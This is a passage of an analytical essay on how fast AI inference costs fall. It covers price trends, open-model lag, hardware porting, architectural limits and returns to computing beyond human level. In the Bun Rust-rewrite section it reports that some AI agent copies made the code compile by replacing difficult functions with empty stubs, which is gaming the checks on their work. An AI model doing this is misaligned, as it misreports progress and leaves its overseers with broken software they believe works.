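| Test | Yearly fall, all best-value models (90% interval) | Open-weight models only | Open-weight models, without hardware gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3 times (2.4 to 11.5) | 4.6 times | 3.2 times (1.5 to 6.8) |
| AIME (mathematics) | 11.7 times (5.3 to 25.9) | 4.7 times | 3.3 times (1.4 to 7.9) |
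| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 4.7 times (0.7 to 32) | Too little data | Too little data |

The last column gives the best available estimate of how quickly better methods reduce running costs, by a factor of about three a year. Gundlach and colleagues assumed a slightly slower hardware trend than Epoch AI's latest figure of 49% a year, but using that figure barely changes the result. The evidence is weakest for programming, the test most like a job, where the interval includes no fall in price.

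Buyers get these savings only if they keep switching to the best-value model. When Gundlach and colleagues included all open-weight models, the fall in the cost of a given GPQA score disappeared after they adjusted for hardware. They suggested this was because developers build many models with other aims, such as speed.

At the same time, the price of getting the best available score rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because leading models were getting larger and reasoning for longer. An ability can get cheaper quickly after it appears, even while each new one costs more at first. If starting prices kept rising, a general system that arrived later might cost more at first.

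*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found much slower price declines. The price of a token halves every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-priced ones. These are declines of 1.9-fold and 1.6-fold a year. But they are for prices within a tier of the market, and the models in each tier keep getting better, so the price of a given ability falls faster. Du's rates are therefore best taken as a cautious lower bound.

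### The same puzzles for 67 cents

OpenAI's o3 gives a rough idea of how quickly an expensive demonstration can become cheap. At launch, its lower-compute setting solved 75.7% of the ARC-AGI puzzles at an estimated $17 to $26 per puzzle, which kept the total within ARC Prize's $10,000 limit for its public leaderboard. Data Phoenix reported an estimate of about $200 per puzzle, based on the price of o1-pro, another OpenAI model.

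The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was weaker than the version it had demonstrated, so customers could not buy the ability they had been shown. According to The Decoder, the released model solved 41% of the puzzles at its low setting and 53% at its medium one. The same could happen with a general system if its developer demonstrated an expensive version and then sold a cheaper, less capable one.

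AIgazine reported that by November 2025, GPT-5.1 was solving 72.8% of the puzzles at $0.67 each. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, celebrated this as a 300-fold improvement in a year, but that figure relies on the $200 estimate of the earlier cost. If the earlier cost was $26, the fall is 39-fold, and if it was $17, the fall is 25-fold. The newer score is also about three points lower. Even a 25-fold fall is faster than the usual five to ten times a year. A person costs about $5 per puzzle, so in 11 months the AI went from several times as expensive as a person to about an eighth as expensive.

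ARC-AGI is a famous test with a narrow format, which makes it easy to optimise for. In March 2025, Data Phoenix reported an estimated score of 4% for o3's low setting on the test's harder successor, ARC-AGI-2. Poetiq's software, running on GPT-5.2, later scored 75%, above the human average of 60%. The Decoder noted an objection that Poetiq's approach was specific to ARC-AGI and might not help with real problems. A general system would have to become cheaper at nearly everything, so its price would probably fall more slowly than the cost of solving one kind of puzzle.

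### From the laboratory to a gaming PC

The time other developers take to catch up is a separate check on the price data. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026 on an index that combines many tests. Using a different index, yaroslavvb (2026) found a similar gap in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, with the open-weight GLM-5.2 matching the level GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier.

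How far open models lag behind closed ones varies by subject, and the lag is six to seven months for cybersecurity skills. The true gap is probably larger than any of these figures because, as Edwards and Emberson (2026) point out in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, the leading laboratories don't always release their best models.

Open models can still need expensive servers, so Epoch AI also looked at models that run on a single gaming graphics card costing less than $2,500. In data up to August 2025, such models matched the best AI of 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, EXAONE 4.0, a 32-billion-parameter model, scored 74% on GPQA Diamond in July 2025, close to the 75% that OpenAI's o1 had scored in December 2024.

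How soon a small model matches a large one depends on the test. Epoch AI lists GPT-4 with 1.8 trillion parameters and a GPQA score of 31%. Ten months after that version of GPT-4 came out, Microsoft's Phi 3 Medium scored 33% with only 14 billion parameters. But Phi 3 was still well behind GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. The first small model in Epoch AI's data to pass GPT-4 there was Google's Gemma 2, which came out two months later and had twice as many parameters as Phi 3. Developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular tests, so Epoch AI thinks the lag between large and small models may be somewhat longer in real use.

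The price data may be a poor guide to a general system. In its 2026 article on inference costs, Epoch AI warned that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks. It also thought that a model below some minimum size probably can't be a capable general agent, however its developers train it. Today's models fall short of skilled people mainly in reliability and judgement, which a small distilled model might lose. If so, a general system's price might fall quickly until its developers reached the minimum size, and after that mostly as fast as chips improved.

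### Why the fall could slow down

The easiest savings probably come first. *The Price of Progress* found that the price of reaching the highest GPQA scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. Models had reached the low scores long before, so developers may already have made many of the easy savings there.

Some savings also run out. The investment firm a16z warned in 2024 that the fall in prices might slow, and said it was unclear how much more could be saved by using fewer bits per parameter. Going from 16 bits to 4 shrinks a model to a quarter of its size, but a developer can do this only once.

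Falling margins are another saving that runs out, because sellers can't keep cutting them once prices are close to cost. On the mathematics test, prices fell 2.5 times as fast among all best-value models as among open-weight ones, which suggests that competition caused much of the fall. On the science test, the difference was only about 15%. Epoch AI's 2025 study had found no clear evidence of shrinking margins.

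Users may also give each job more computing as the price of computing falls. In Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, a speaker from the testing firm Artificial Analysis reported that a given level of intelligence became 10 to 100 times cheaper within 6 to 18 months, but that an agent may take 20 to 100 turns to finish one task. An agent's bill can therefore rise even though each step costs less.

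Demand for a general system could make chips more expensive. Suppose a copy needs ten chips and does work that a person would charge $150 an hour for. If each chip rents for $3 an hour, the copy costs $30 an hour to run, but its owner could pay up to $15 an hour per chip before a person became the better choice. If there weren't enough chips, rents could rise towards $15, and customers might pay almost as much for the AI as for a person until chip supply caught up with demand. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build.

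If costs fall 4.5-fold a year, a doubling of rents would add less than six months to the price delay for a system that still costs more than a person. A shortage of chips would lengthen the numbers delay more than the price delay.

### The delay at measured rates

Costs fall about 4.5-fold a year when chips improve 1.49-fold a year and methods improve threefold. The table compares that rate with slower and faster ones. The highest starting price, $2.5 million an hour, is the top of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's range.

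| Source of the rate | Yearly fall | $10,000 to $150 an hour | $10,000 to $10 | $2.5 million to $150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips alone | 1.49 times | 10.5 years | 17 years | 24 years |
| Du, mid-priced models | 1.56 times | 9.4 years | 15 years | 22 years |
| Du, economy models | 1.88 times | 6.7 years | 11 years | 15 years |
| Chips, plus smaller models from more efficient training | 2.2 times | 5.5 years | 9 years | 12.6 years |
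| Chips and all methods | 4.5 times | 2.8 years | 4.6 years | 6.5 years |
| Top of Epoch AI's 2026 range | 10 times | 1.8 years | 3 years | 4.2 years |

If chips improve only 1.4-fold a year, close to the older estimates, a thousandfold fall in cost takes about 20 years from hardware alone and just under five if better methods are included. The uncertainty in the price data matters more, since a thousandfold fall takes between three and eight years across the 90% interval for GPQA prices.

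How slowly costs must fall for the delay to last ten years depends on the starting and target prices. A system that starts at $10,000 an hour would take a decade to reach $150 an hour only if costs fell about 1.5-fold a year or less. Improvements in chips alone lower costs almost that fast, so better methods would have to contribute almost nothing. For the same system to take a decade to reach $10, costs would have to fall no more than twofold a year, which leaves at most 1.34-fold for methods. A system that starts at $2.5 million an hour would take a decade to reach even $150 if costs fell 2.6-fold a year. Methods could then improve nearly 1.8-fold a year, which is well below the measured threefold but within its margin of error.

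The delay could also last a decade if costs fall quickly at first and then more slowly. Suppose the price falls by a factor of 31 in the first year and 1.7 in each later year, the fastest and slowest rates that Gundlach and colleagues found on GPQA. A system that starts at $10,000 an hour would reach $150 in about two and a half years and $10 in seven and a half. One that starts at $2.5 million an hour would take nearly 13 years to reach $150.

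## When the software would have to be redesigned

The prices behind these rates come from a market in which developers constantly replace old models with new ones. The owners of a first general system might prefer to keep it and run it on more and better hardware. That works only while the design can use the extra hardware. After that they need a new design, which usually means training again, and the new system may be less capable than the old one.

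### Porting, optimising and redesigning

*Porting* moves a design to other hardware, and *optimising* makes the same design run more cheaply. *Redesigning* replaces the architecture, meaning the system's basic parts and how they connect.

A language model is fairly easy to move to a different kind of chip because it is a huge file of numbers and a short description of what to calculate with them. Engineers have to rewrite the *kernels*, the routines that do the calculations on a particular chip, but they can keep the numbers.

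*DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) tracks how quickly engineers got DeepSeek's V4 Pro running well on different chips. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released the model in April 2026 for anyone to download. It worked well on Nvidia's chips on the day of its release. On AMD's MI355X it ran, but wrote only one or two tokens a second for each user. Within 26 days, AMD's engineers had raised its output on that chip more than 100-fold, mostly by replacing slow general-purpose routines with ones written for the chip.

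Optimisation helped much less where the first version was already good. On Nvidia's B200, better software raised tokens per unit of power about 1.7-fold in six weeks. AMD's hundredfold gain came mostly from fixing a poor first version. A general system that looks very expensive on unfamiliar chips could likewise become much cheaper within a month, but its developers would probably have tuned it for their own chips before anyone saw the price.

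Ports can also fail without anyone noticing. One of Nvidia's own programs for running models was written as if one dimension of the network were always 4,096, but V4 Pro needed 7,168. Nvidia's engineers removed the error message instead of fixing the underlying problem. For more than a week, the program ran V4 Pro at its default settings without crashing but produced invalid text.

Redesigning costs far more, because numbers learned for one architecture are generally useless in another. In the earlier example, a new training run took 100 days and cost about $1 billion, and the developer would also have to pay for the experiments that led to the design. Smaller changes can be cheaper. In 2025, for example, DeepSeek reduced the computation an existing model needed to refer back to earlier text by training it further, instead of training a new model from scratch.

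| Change | What the owner replaces | Time | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Port | Hardware and the code closest to it | From the same day to many months | None |
| Optimise | Code, number formats, the division of work among chips | Weeks to months | None or a little |
| Redesign | The architecture | Months once someone has the idea, and an unknown time before that | Usually a full run |

The measured rates at which prices fall already include the effect of many redesigns, because they follow whichever model is the best value at the time. Adding time for an ordinary redesign to the delays calculated from those rates would therefore count it twice. A redesign would lengthen the delay if the idea for it took unusually long to find, or if training had become too expensive to repeat.

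### Steps that have to run in order

Extra processors help only with work that they can divide among themselves. Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967, gives the result:

**speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ n)**

Here *p* is the share of the work that can be divided among processors and *n* is the number of processors. Suppose a job takes one processor 100 hours and 95% of it can be divided. A thousand processors finish the divisible part in about six minutes, but the remaining five hours of work take as long as before. The whole job runs about 20 times as fast, and a million processors would hardly improve on that.

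| Work that must run in order | Speedup with 100 processors | With 1,000 | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 times | 9.9 times | 10 times |
| 5% | 17 times | 20 times | 20 times |
| 1% | 50 times | 91 times | 100 times |
| 0.1% | 91 times | 500 times | 1,000 times |

Amdahl's law implies that more processors alone could make a human-speed system think 1,000 times as fast only if less than 0.1% of its work had to be done in sequence. The law is much less of an obstacle to running more copies, because each copy has its own job, so it affects the performance delay more than the price or numbers delay.

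The design of language models requires some steps to run in sequence. Each token depends on the ones before it, and to produce a token the chips have to work through the network's layers in order. More chips can share the work within a layer, but they can't start on the next layer until that work is finished.

Developers can loosen this limit a little without a new architecture. In *multi-token prediction*, a small extra part of the model predicts several tokens ahead, and the full model checks all the predictions at once. Shan and colleagues found that, on AMD's chips, this multiplied V4 Pro's total output at a given speed per user. It helped less when the chips were already busy with many users, because checking the predictions uses spare arithmetic capacity.

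The change from recurrent networks to transformers went much further. A recurrent network, such as the LSTM, reads text one word at a time and carries a running summary forward. To process the thousandth word, it first has to process the 999 before it, even in training, when the whole text is available from the start. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) replaced the running summary with *attention*, which compares each word with the others, so chips could process all the words of a training text at once. The paper's best translation model was trained in three and a half days on eight graphics chips.

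Optimisation could not have removed the waiting from an ordinary LSTM, because each step needs the result of the one before. Developers had to switch to a new design, the transformer, and train new models from scratch. Transformers avoid the wait only during training, and they still normally generate text one token at a time.

Loosemore and Goertzel argued that a faster clock could always speed up an AI with difficult software. It would speed up every step, including those that have to run in order, but clock speeds have risen little since the mid-2000s. Chips have improved mainly by doing more calculations at once, so buying the next generation would not give the owners of a general system the kind of speed this argument depends on.

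### When everything connects to everything

A system can also run short of capacity for moving information between its parts. Loosemore and Goertzel gave the example of a working memory in which every item has to connect to every other. With *m* items, the number of connections is

**m × (m − 1) ÷ 2**

If every item in a system's memory must connect to every other, ten times as many items need about 100 times as many connections. A hundred items need 4,950 connections, and 1,000 need almost 500,000. Loosemore and Goertzel thought this growth might prevent a system from thinking more deeply, however much hardware its owners bought.

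They didn't expect it to stop the early part of an intelligence explosion. Signals in the brain are so slow that a machine with the same layout would exchange information only about once a millisecond, and its signals could be made much faster. At 1,000 times that speed, it would have a microsecond for each exchange. Light travels about 200 metres through optical fibre in that time, so the machine would have to fit into a large hall. A system spread over a data-centre campus would need a design in which distant parts communicate less often.

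Transformers have almost exactly the kind of memory that Loosemore and Goertzel described. Standard attention compares every token with all the earlier ones. In each layer, this takes about 50 million comparisons for a 10,000-token document and 500 billion for a million tokens. The redesign that allowed tokens to be processed in parallel during training, rather than one after another, thus created a new limit on long documents.

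DeepSeek responded by redesigning attention so that its V4 models store compressed summaries of earlier text and look up only the parts that seem relevant. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that at a million tokens, the stored record is about 2% as large as in a common transformer design. Storing most of the numbers in 8 bits instead of 16 accounts for a factor of nearly two, and the new design accounts for most of the remaining factor of about 25.

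In the earlier example, moving such records cut the number of copies a machine could run to 48,000. If developers could shrink the records to 2% of their size, the machine could run the full 580,000, twelve times as many on the same chips.

A few months after V4, DeepSeek changed the architecture again. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a 40-layer model in which most of the tokens it reads can skip the full computation of the last 20 layers. Layers also share stored records instead of each keeping its own. So a company that already has the staff and equipment can make substantial changes to an architecture within months.

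The same model is a *mixture of experts*, another design that saves arithmetic. Much of its network consists of many small sub-networks, called "experts", and the model selects a few of them for each token. Its main network has 552 billion parameters, but only 16 billion are active when it writes a token and 8 billion when it reads one. Writing a token would take about 35 times as much arithmetic if all 552 billion were active.

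In exchange, the chips have to communicate more. The experts are on different chips, so each token's data must travel to the right chips and back. Nvidia's GB300 system joins 72 chips in one fast network, while its B200 and B300 servers join eight and use slower links between servers. Shan and colleagues found that the smaller groups reached their limit much sooner when running V4 Pro. On release day, the GB200, another 72-chip system, achieved up to five times the B200's results, though part of that difference came from a better way of dividing the work.

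Training has a similar problem, because the chips repeatedly have to combine what each has learned from its share of the data. Meta reported in 2024 that its Llama 3 training ran at 43% of the chips' rated speed on 8,192 chips and 41% on 16,384. Doubling the number of chips gave about 1.9 times the computing, so at that scale communication reduced the benefit of adding chips only slightly.

Ege Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph estimated in 2024 that, with the technology of the time, three-month training runs would start to lose much of their efficiency above about 10²⁸ FLOP and become impossible above about 10³¹. Grok 4's training run used about a twentieth of the first figure. These limits come from a theoretical model, not measurements, and they noted that differently shaped networks or larger batches of data could permit much bigger runs. Developers would therefore have to change the network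 or how they train it, because adding more chips of the same kind would not be enough.

### A design that fits one kind of chip

In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker argued that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it isn't the best idea. One of her examples was a neural network that learned to recognise cats, which took Google 16,000 processor cores in 2012. A year later, other researchers did the same task with two ordinary processor cores and four graphics chips, which happen to be very good at the multiplications neural networks need.

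The lottery could shorten the delay or lengthen it. Today's designs won partly because they suit chips that manufacturers make in large numbers, so a first general system descended from them would start on hardware that is easy to buy. But a better design might need a kind of chip that hardly anyone makes, and the system's owners would then have to wait for manufacturers to make it or adapt the design to ordinary chips. Loosemore and Goertzel named unusual hardware as one reason the first doubling of intelligence might take five years.

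DeepSeek's attempt to switch from Nvidia to Huawei's Ascend chips is a recent test of how hard it is to change hardware. Chinese regulators encouraged the switch after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. The Financial Times reported that the company then failed to complete a successful training run on the Ascend chips, even with Huawei engineers on site, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* suggests that the effort to prove Chinese chips were good enough probably led to a failed run and delayed V4 by months.

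DeepSeek did better at running models on Ascend. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek V4 delay shows shift to China chips, says CCTV account* (2026) cites a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster as saying that the company spent months reworking its software for the chips. Fortune (2026) reported that Huawei promised full support for V4 when DeepSeek released it in April. TrendForce, a market research firm, noted that in the past only Nvidia's chips could run a new model on its release day, while other chips usually lagged by months.

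By December 2026 the port was handling a substantial part of DeepSeek's business. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that V4.1 Flash was generating about 138 tokens a second for each request on Ascend 950 chips. The requests averaged 98,000 tokens, and the median wait for the first token was 0.28 seconds, partly because DeepSeek had already processed and stored most of the input. To reach these speeds, its engineers had to optimise the kernels, communication between chips, memory use and scheduling. The same software also runs on Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

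Training is harder to move to other chips because thousands of them have to stay synchronized for weeks, and small errors can build up and ruin the result. The South China Morning Post reported in its coverage of V4 that the most advanced Chinese models still depended on American chips for training, although analysts cited by the state-affiliated account said some models were now trained and run entirely on Chinese hardware.

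V4 was also unusually easy to port to Ascend because, according to Shan and colleagues, DeepSeek had designed it partly with those chips in mind. Moving a finished system to a chip its designers had never considered could take longer. Still, V4 Pro became usable on AMD's chips in less than a month. For a general system built like today's models, changing chips should add months rather than years to the delay.

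Some hardware would make even an ordinary copy impossible. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, proposed in 2022 that future systems might learn to exploit the physical quirks of one particular device. He called this "mortal computation", because what the system has learned is useful only on that device and is lost when the device fails. Instead of copying a file, the owners would have to train each new machine, perhaps by having it imitate the first, so it could take a long time to produce many such systems even if the hardware was cheap.

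### A system too tangled to extend

Kristinn Thórisson, an AI researcher in Iceland, spent about two decades building systems out of separate hand-made parts. This method worked for many systems, including software for Honda's humanoid robot ASIMO. But when he tried to extend it to a system that could learn unfamiliar tasks after leaving the laboratory, he concluded that no amount of adjustment would be enough.

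MIRI's *Kristinn Thórisson on constructivist AI* explains that functions such as attention, learning and reasoning affect nearly everything else in a mind. Engineers can't understand such a system by changing one part at a time, because the number of possible interactions grows too fast. If they leave out an important function, the rest may behave like a different system. Adding computing power makes the system run faster but doesn't make it easier to extend.

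Thórisson proposed that people design only a small "seed" that builds and reorganises the rest of the system itself. The system would need to monitor its own operation to identify which of its methods worked. It would also need a programming language made of very small pieces with predictable running times, because a system that rewrites itself while acting in the world has to predict how long its own computations will take. His team's prototype, AERA, learned to conduct a spoken interview by watching people do it. When the team later tried to give AERA a form of curiosity, Thórisson found the addition easy, which he took as a sign that the approach was right.

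One prototype that learned one kind of conversation is weak evidence for his larger hypothesis that only self-constructing systems can become generally intelligent. He also dismissed the idea of reaching general AI by extending existing techniques, comparing it to cows practising the pole vault to reach the moon. The systems that have since come closest to general AI were developed from such techniques. Developers write a comparatively short program, and training produces nearly everything else, so these systems have far less hand-made structure that could become tangled.

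Part of Thórisson's argument still applies. A trained language model can't rebuild its own architecture, and engineers increasingly surround it with hand-written software that gives it tools, memory and other agents to work with. That software could become as tangled as the systems he gave up on, but developers can replace it without retraining the model.

### When ability levels off

A design may keep every chip busy and still gain less and less from additional computing, as the LSTM did. Jared Kaplan and colleagues reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that LSTMs predicted the first words of a passage about as well as transformers. But LSTMs stopped benefiting from further context after fewer than 100 tokens, while transformers kept improving throughout the passage.

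Staying with the old design therefore became more expensive as developers aimed higher. Gundlach and colleagues measured a 29-fold gap for their harder standard. At that gap, a result that cost $100 million with a transformer would cost $2.9 billion with an LSTM. At some point, a redesign and a new training run cost less than buying more hardware for the old design.

It is hard for developers to tell when a design has reached its limit, because test results may also level off when the test is nearly solved, good training data is running out, or the training method is poor. DeepSeek made R1 by giving an existing model, V3, further training in long reasoning. R1 was much better at mathematics and programming, with the same architecture. Developers who had taken V3's results as the limit of its design would have replaced the architecture when further training was enough to improve the results.

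If language models level off below human level, as Byrnes expects, somebody has to find a better design before there can be a first general system, so the search doesn't count towards the delay after that system. The search would add to the performance delay only if the plateau came between human level and 1,000 times human level, and even then the price of human-level work could keep falling.

Nobody can schedule the discovery of a new architecture. The LSTM dates from 1997, and the transformer came 20 years later, in 2017. Much of that gap is weak evidence of how hard the idea was to find, because until about 2012 few researchers were training neural networks on chips that could have made use of it. Progress was fast after the discovery, and within three years OpenAI released GPT-3, a transformer with 175 billion parameters.

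### Half a million lines in 11 days

AI has recently made rewriting large programs much faster. Before AI agents, companies avoided such rewrites because other developers kept adding features to the old version while the new one was being built. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how a rewrite estimated at nine months could take two years or more.

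Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, consisted of 535,496 lines of code in the programming language Zig. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it to Rust, a language that automatically prevents many memory errors. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he did this in 11 days with an early version of Claude Fable 5, a model from Anthropic, his employer. Up to 64 copies of the model worked at a time. For each copy that wrote code, at least two others checked that code for mistakes.

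Using the AI would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew the program well would have needed about a year. At $150 an hour and 2,000 hours a year each, they would have cost $900,000. The AI therefore did the work for less than a fifth of the price and in about a thirtieth of the time.

GitHub similarly rewrote the software for its Copilot agent in Rust. Engineer's Codex (2026), in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, reports that the new version has more than 800,000 lines of Rust and took about three and a half months. One engineer, Stephen Toub of Microsoft, did most of the work with support from a team. He estimated that it took about $120,000 in tokens and three weeks of his own time, and thought a whole team would once have needed a year or two. According to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite*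 (2026), the team made the change in 128 steps and kept releasing new versions throughout.

These were ports, so the engineers could learn from the old program what the new one should do. Bun's tests make more than a million checks and don't depend on the language Bun is written in. When Sumner first ran the full set on the new version, 972 test files failed, but two days later only 23 did. In a smaller port, of the Ladybird browser's JavaScript engine, the developer required the old and new versions to produce byte-for-byte identical output (quoted in Willison 2026).

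The tests also revealed that, at one stage, some of the copies working on Bun had made the program compile by replacing difficult functions with empty ones. Sumner changed the reviewers' instructions and the problem stopped within hours. The finished port still introduced 19 known faults that the tests had missed, mostly where a line of code looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. In one case, Rust removed an instruction from the released version because it was inside a check meant only for testing.

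The new version of Bun fixed 128 bugs and used far less memory in some jobs, but it was only 2% to 5% faster. Sumner had deliberately kept the old architecture, so the program still had to do most of the same computation. Making an expensive general AI a thousand times cheaper to run would take much more than a faithful translation of its code.

AI could still help a great deal with porting and optimising. A new kernel has to give the same numbers as the old one, apart from small rounding differences, and a computer can check that in seconds. If AI agents can do in weeks what took DeepSeek's engineers months, changing chips would hardly delay a general system.

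A newly designed mind has no old version whose output it should match. If it is better, it will give different answers, and someone has to judge whether those are better too. Engineer's Codex likewise points out that people often discover what entirely new software should do only by building and trying it. Test scores help, but a model can do well on tests and still lack the judgement that a skilled job requires.

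Small experiments can mislead as well. They would have understated the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, and some other ideas work well in small networks but fail in large ones. Unless AI becomes very good at choosing which experiments to run, developers will need full-size training runs to answer some questions about a new design. These runs take 100 days each, so a developer can finish only three in a year if each depends on the result of the last.

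## What more computing buys beyond human level

If a general system's design can use more hardware and its owners can afford to buy more, they can run more copies, speed up each copy, or improve each copy's reasoning with a larger model or more reasoning time. The performance delay ends when some mix of these produces discoveries at 100 to 1,000 times the human rate.

| Route | What it needs from the hardware | What holds it back |
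|---|---|---|
| More copies | More chips | The total stock of chips |
| Faster thinking | Faster memory and faster links between chips | The time it takes to move data at every step |
| Better thinking | More calculations, in training or on each problem | How much the design gains from them |

### More copies

In the earlier example, the world's AI chips at the end of 2025 could run about 64 million copies of a large model, each writing 100 tokens a second. If a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, as Aschenbrenner assumes, these copies would do as much thinking as 3.8 billion people. If we suppose, for illustration, that the world has ten million researchers, that is 380 times as many, which is well within the yardstick.

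Suppose every AI chip in the world worked on research, with none left for experiments. If the system needed 720 times as much computing for every task, as in the earlier expensive example, the chips would do only as much thinking as about 5 million people. Matching 100 times the world's researchers would then take nearly six years if the stock of chips grew 2.5-fold a year and nothing else improved. It would take about two and a half years if better methods also cut the computing needed by a factor of three a year. Reaching 1,000 times would take eight years without better methods and just under four with them.

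They also assume that twice as many researchers make twice as many discoveries, which is doubtful. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), Marcus Hutter, who works on the mathematical theory of AI, imagined a society of software minds with a growing supply of computing. He argued that if all the extra computing went into adding minds, no single mind would become much more intelligent, though the larger society might produce more inventions per year. He pointed out that an ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant, but he saw no clear link between the number of individuals who take part in a decision and the quality of the result.

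### Faster thinking

Making one copy faster is harder, because the chips have to read all the model's active parameters for every token, which is 1,000 gigabytes in the earlier example. Sixteen H100s can together read about 54,000 gigabytes a second, so a copy running on them can write at most about 54 tokens a second. Running many copies together, as Cannell suggested, makes each one cheaper but no faster.

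The owners could spread the parameters over more chips. Five hundred H100s could in principle read them about 1,700 times a second, fast enough for 1,000 times human speed. But the chips would then have to finish each token in 0.6 milliseconds. In a network of 100 layers, that leaves six microseconds per layer, including the time the chips need to exchange results before starting the next one. An exchange among that many chips can easily take several microseconds, and adding chips doesn't shorten it.

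Current models are already fast by this measure. Claude Opus 5 generates 52.8 tokens a second, which is 32 times Aschenbrenner's figure for a person. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, a much smaller model, generates 138, or 83 times his figure. Specialised chips that keep the parameters beside the arithmetic circuits can go faster. But a model may need more tokens than a person to do the same thinking. If Opus 5 needs ten tokens where a person needs one, it is only about three times as fast.

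A faster mind also has to wait longer, by its own clock, for everything else. At 100 times human speed, a one-day experiment would seem to take 100 days. Hutter argued that such a mind could reflect more on each observation and would probably make better decisions, but that there may be a limit to what anyone can do with limited information. The extra wait disappears if the mind's surroundings speed up equally, which is possible in a simulation but not in a clinical trial.

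### The case for poor returns

Of the ways more computing could take an AI beyond human level, better thinking is the most disputed. Hutter distinguished it from speed, noting that people are more intelligent than dogs, but not because they are faster. A program that gives the same answers in half the time has arguably not become more intelligent.

Ozkural estimated how much newer chips would speed up a general system, but warned that an exponential increase in computing speed may bring only a linear increase in intelligence. He reasoned that a system that searches through all possible programs needs twice as much time for each bit of length it adds, because there are twice as many programs of 21 bits as of 20 bits. With 1,000 times as much computing, it can find solutions only ten bits longer.

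Ozkural himself advised some skepticism about this. It applies most directly to a system that searches blindly, while a system that learns can skip most of the possibilities, as AlphaGo Zero did in Go.

Intelligence may also have a ceiling. No amount of computing can improve on a noughts and crosses player who never makes a mistake. Chess has a perfect strategy too, though no computer could find it by searching every line to the end. Hutter had helped to define a general measure of intelligence, the average ability to achieve goals across all computable environments, which has a highest possible score. He doubted that people are close to that score but couldn't rule it out.

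In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad makes a more empirical case against the idea that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Such a fast rise requires growth that keeps accelerating, and accelerating growth has a poor record of lasting. In 1960, researchers extrapolated the accelerating growth of the world's population and calculated that the population would become infinite by 2026.

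Thorstad relies on a 2022 survey by Thompson and colleagues for evidence of how more computing affects performance in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs. In each, the computing used had grown exponentially while performance had improved only linearly. Thorstad adds that the number of transistors on the best chips grew 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and that hardly anyone would call computers 33 million times more intelligent.

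He also argued that chips were nearing physical limits, since the smallest transistors were only about ten atoms across and many forecasters expected Moore's law to end within the decade. So far, though, chip performance per dollar has kept rising.

### Why small gains can matter

The contrast between exponential and linear growth depends partly on the choice of scale. Players' strength in chess and Go is usually given as an Elo rating, which is calculated from results:

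**expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−rating gap ÷ 400))**

A player rated 400 Elo points above an opponent has ten-to-one odds of winning, and an 800-point lead makes the odds 100 to one. If every tenfold increase in computing added 400 points, the rating would rise linearly while the odds of beating the original opponent rose tenfold each time. Thorstad asks people who believe in fast growth to name a measure that grows exponentially, and the odds of winning are such a measure.

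That doesn't refute him, because a better chance of beating one opponent doesn't amount to making more discoveries. Hutter gave a similar example in which rescaling a measure turns steady progress towards perfect chess into a rise to infinity, and he thought the original scale more sensible. Neither ratings nor test scores measure the rate of research, which is what matters for the performance delay. Thorstad's evidence also has little bearing on extra copies, which need no gain in intelligence.

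*Complexity no Bar to AI*, by the essayist Gwern Branwen, disputes a related argument that a superhuman AI would be only slightly more useful than a person. The argument draws on computational complexity, the study of how fast problems get harder as they get bigger. Many important problems seem to get harder so fast that an enormous computer could solve only slightly larger cases than a small computer could.

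Gwern disputes nearly every step of this argument. The steep growth in required computing usually applies to finding perfect solutions in the worst case, which people rarely need. For example, a standard exact method for finding the shortest route through a set of cities takes roughly twice as much work for each added city, so a thousandfold increase in computing would let it handle only about ten more. Yet by 2007 researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.05% of the shortest possible.

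Small advantages can also compound into large ones. By Gwern's figures, the best chess program of 2016 would have had an expected score of 94% against Magnus Carlsen at his peak. If draws are ignored, it would have won 99.8% of five-game matches. Small advantages also compound in any long project where one mistake spoils the result. A 20-step project succeeds 12% of the time if each step has a 10% chance of a mistake, and 82% of the time if that chance is 1%.

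This is a good reply to the claim that AI can't be much more useful than people, but a weaker argument that AI could do research at 1,000 times the human rate. In chess, a slight edge over an opponent is enough to win, but a disease doesn't become easier to cure because one laboratory is slightly better than another. Fewer mistakes do make longer projects possible, though. If a system's chance of a mistake at each step falls by half, it can complete projects about twice as long with the same chance of success.

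### Puzzles, speedruns and 4,000 mathematics problems

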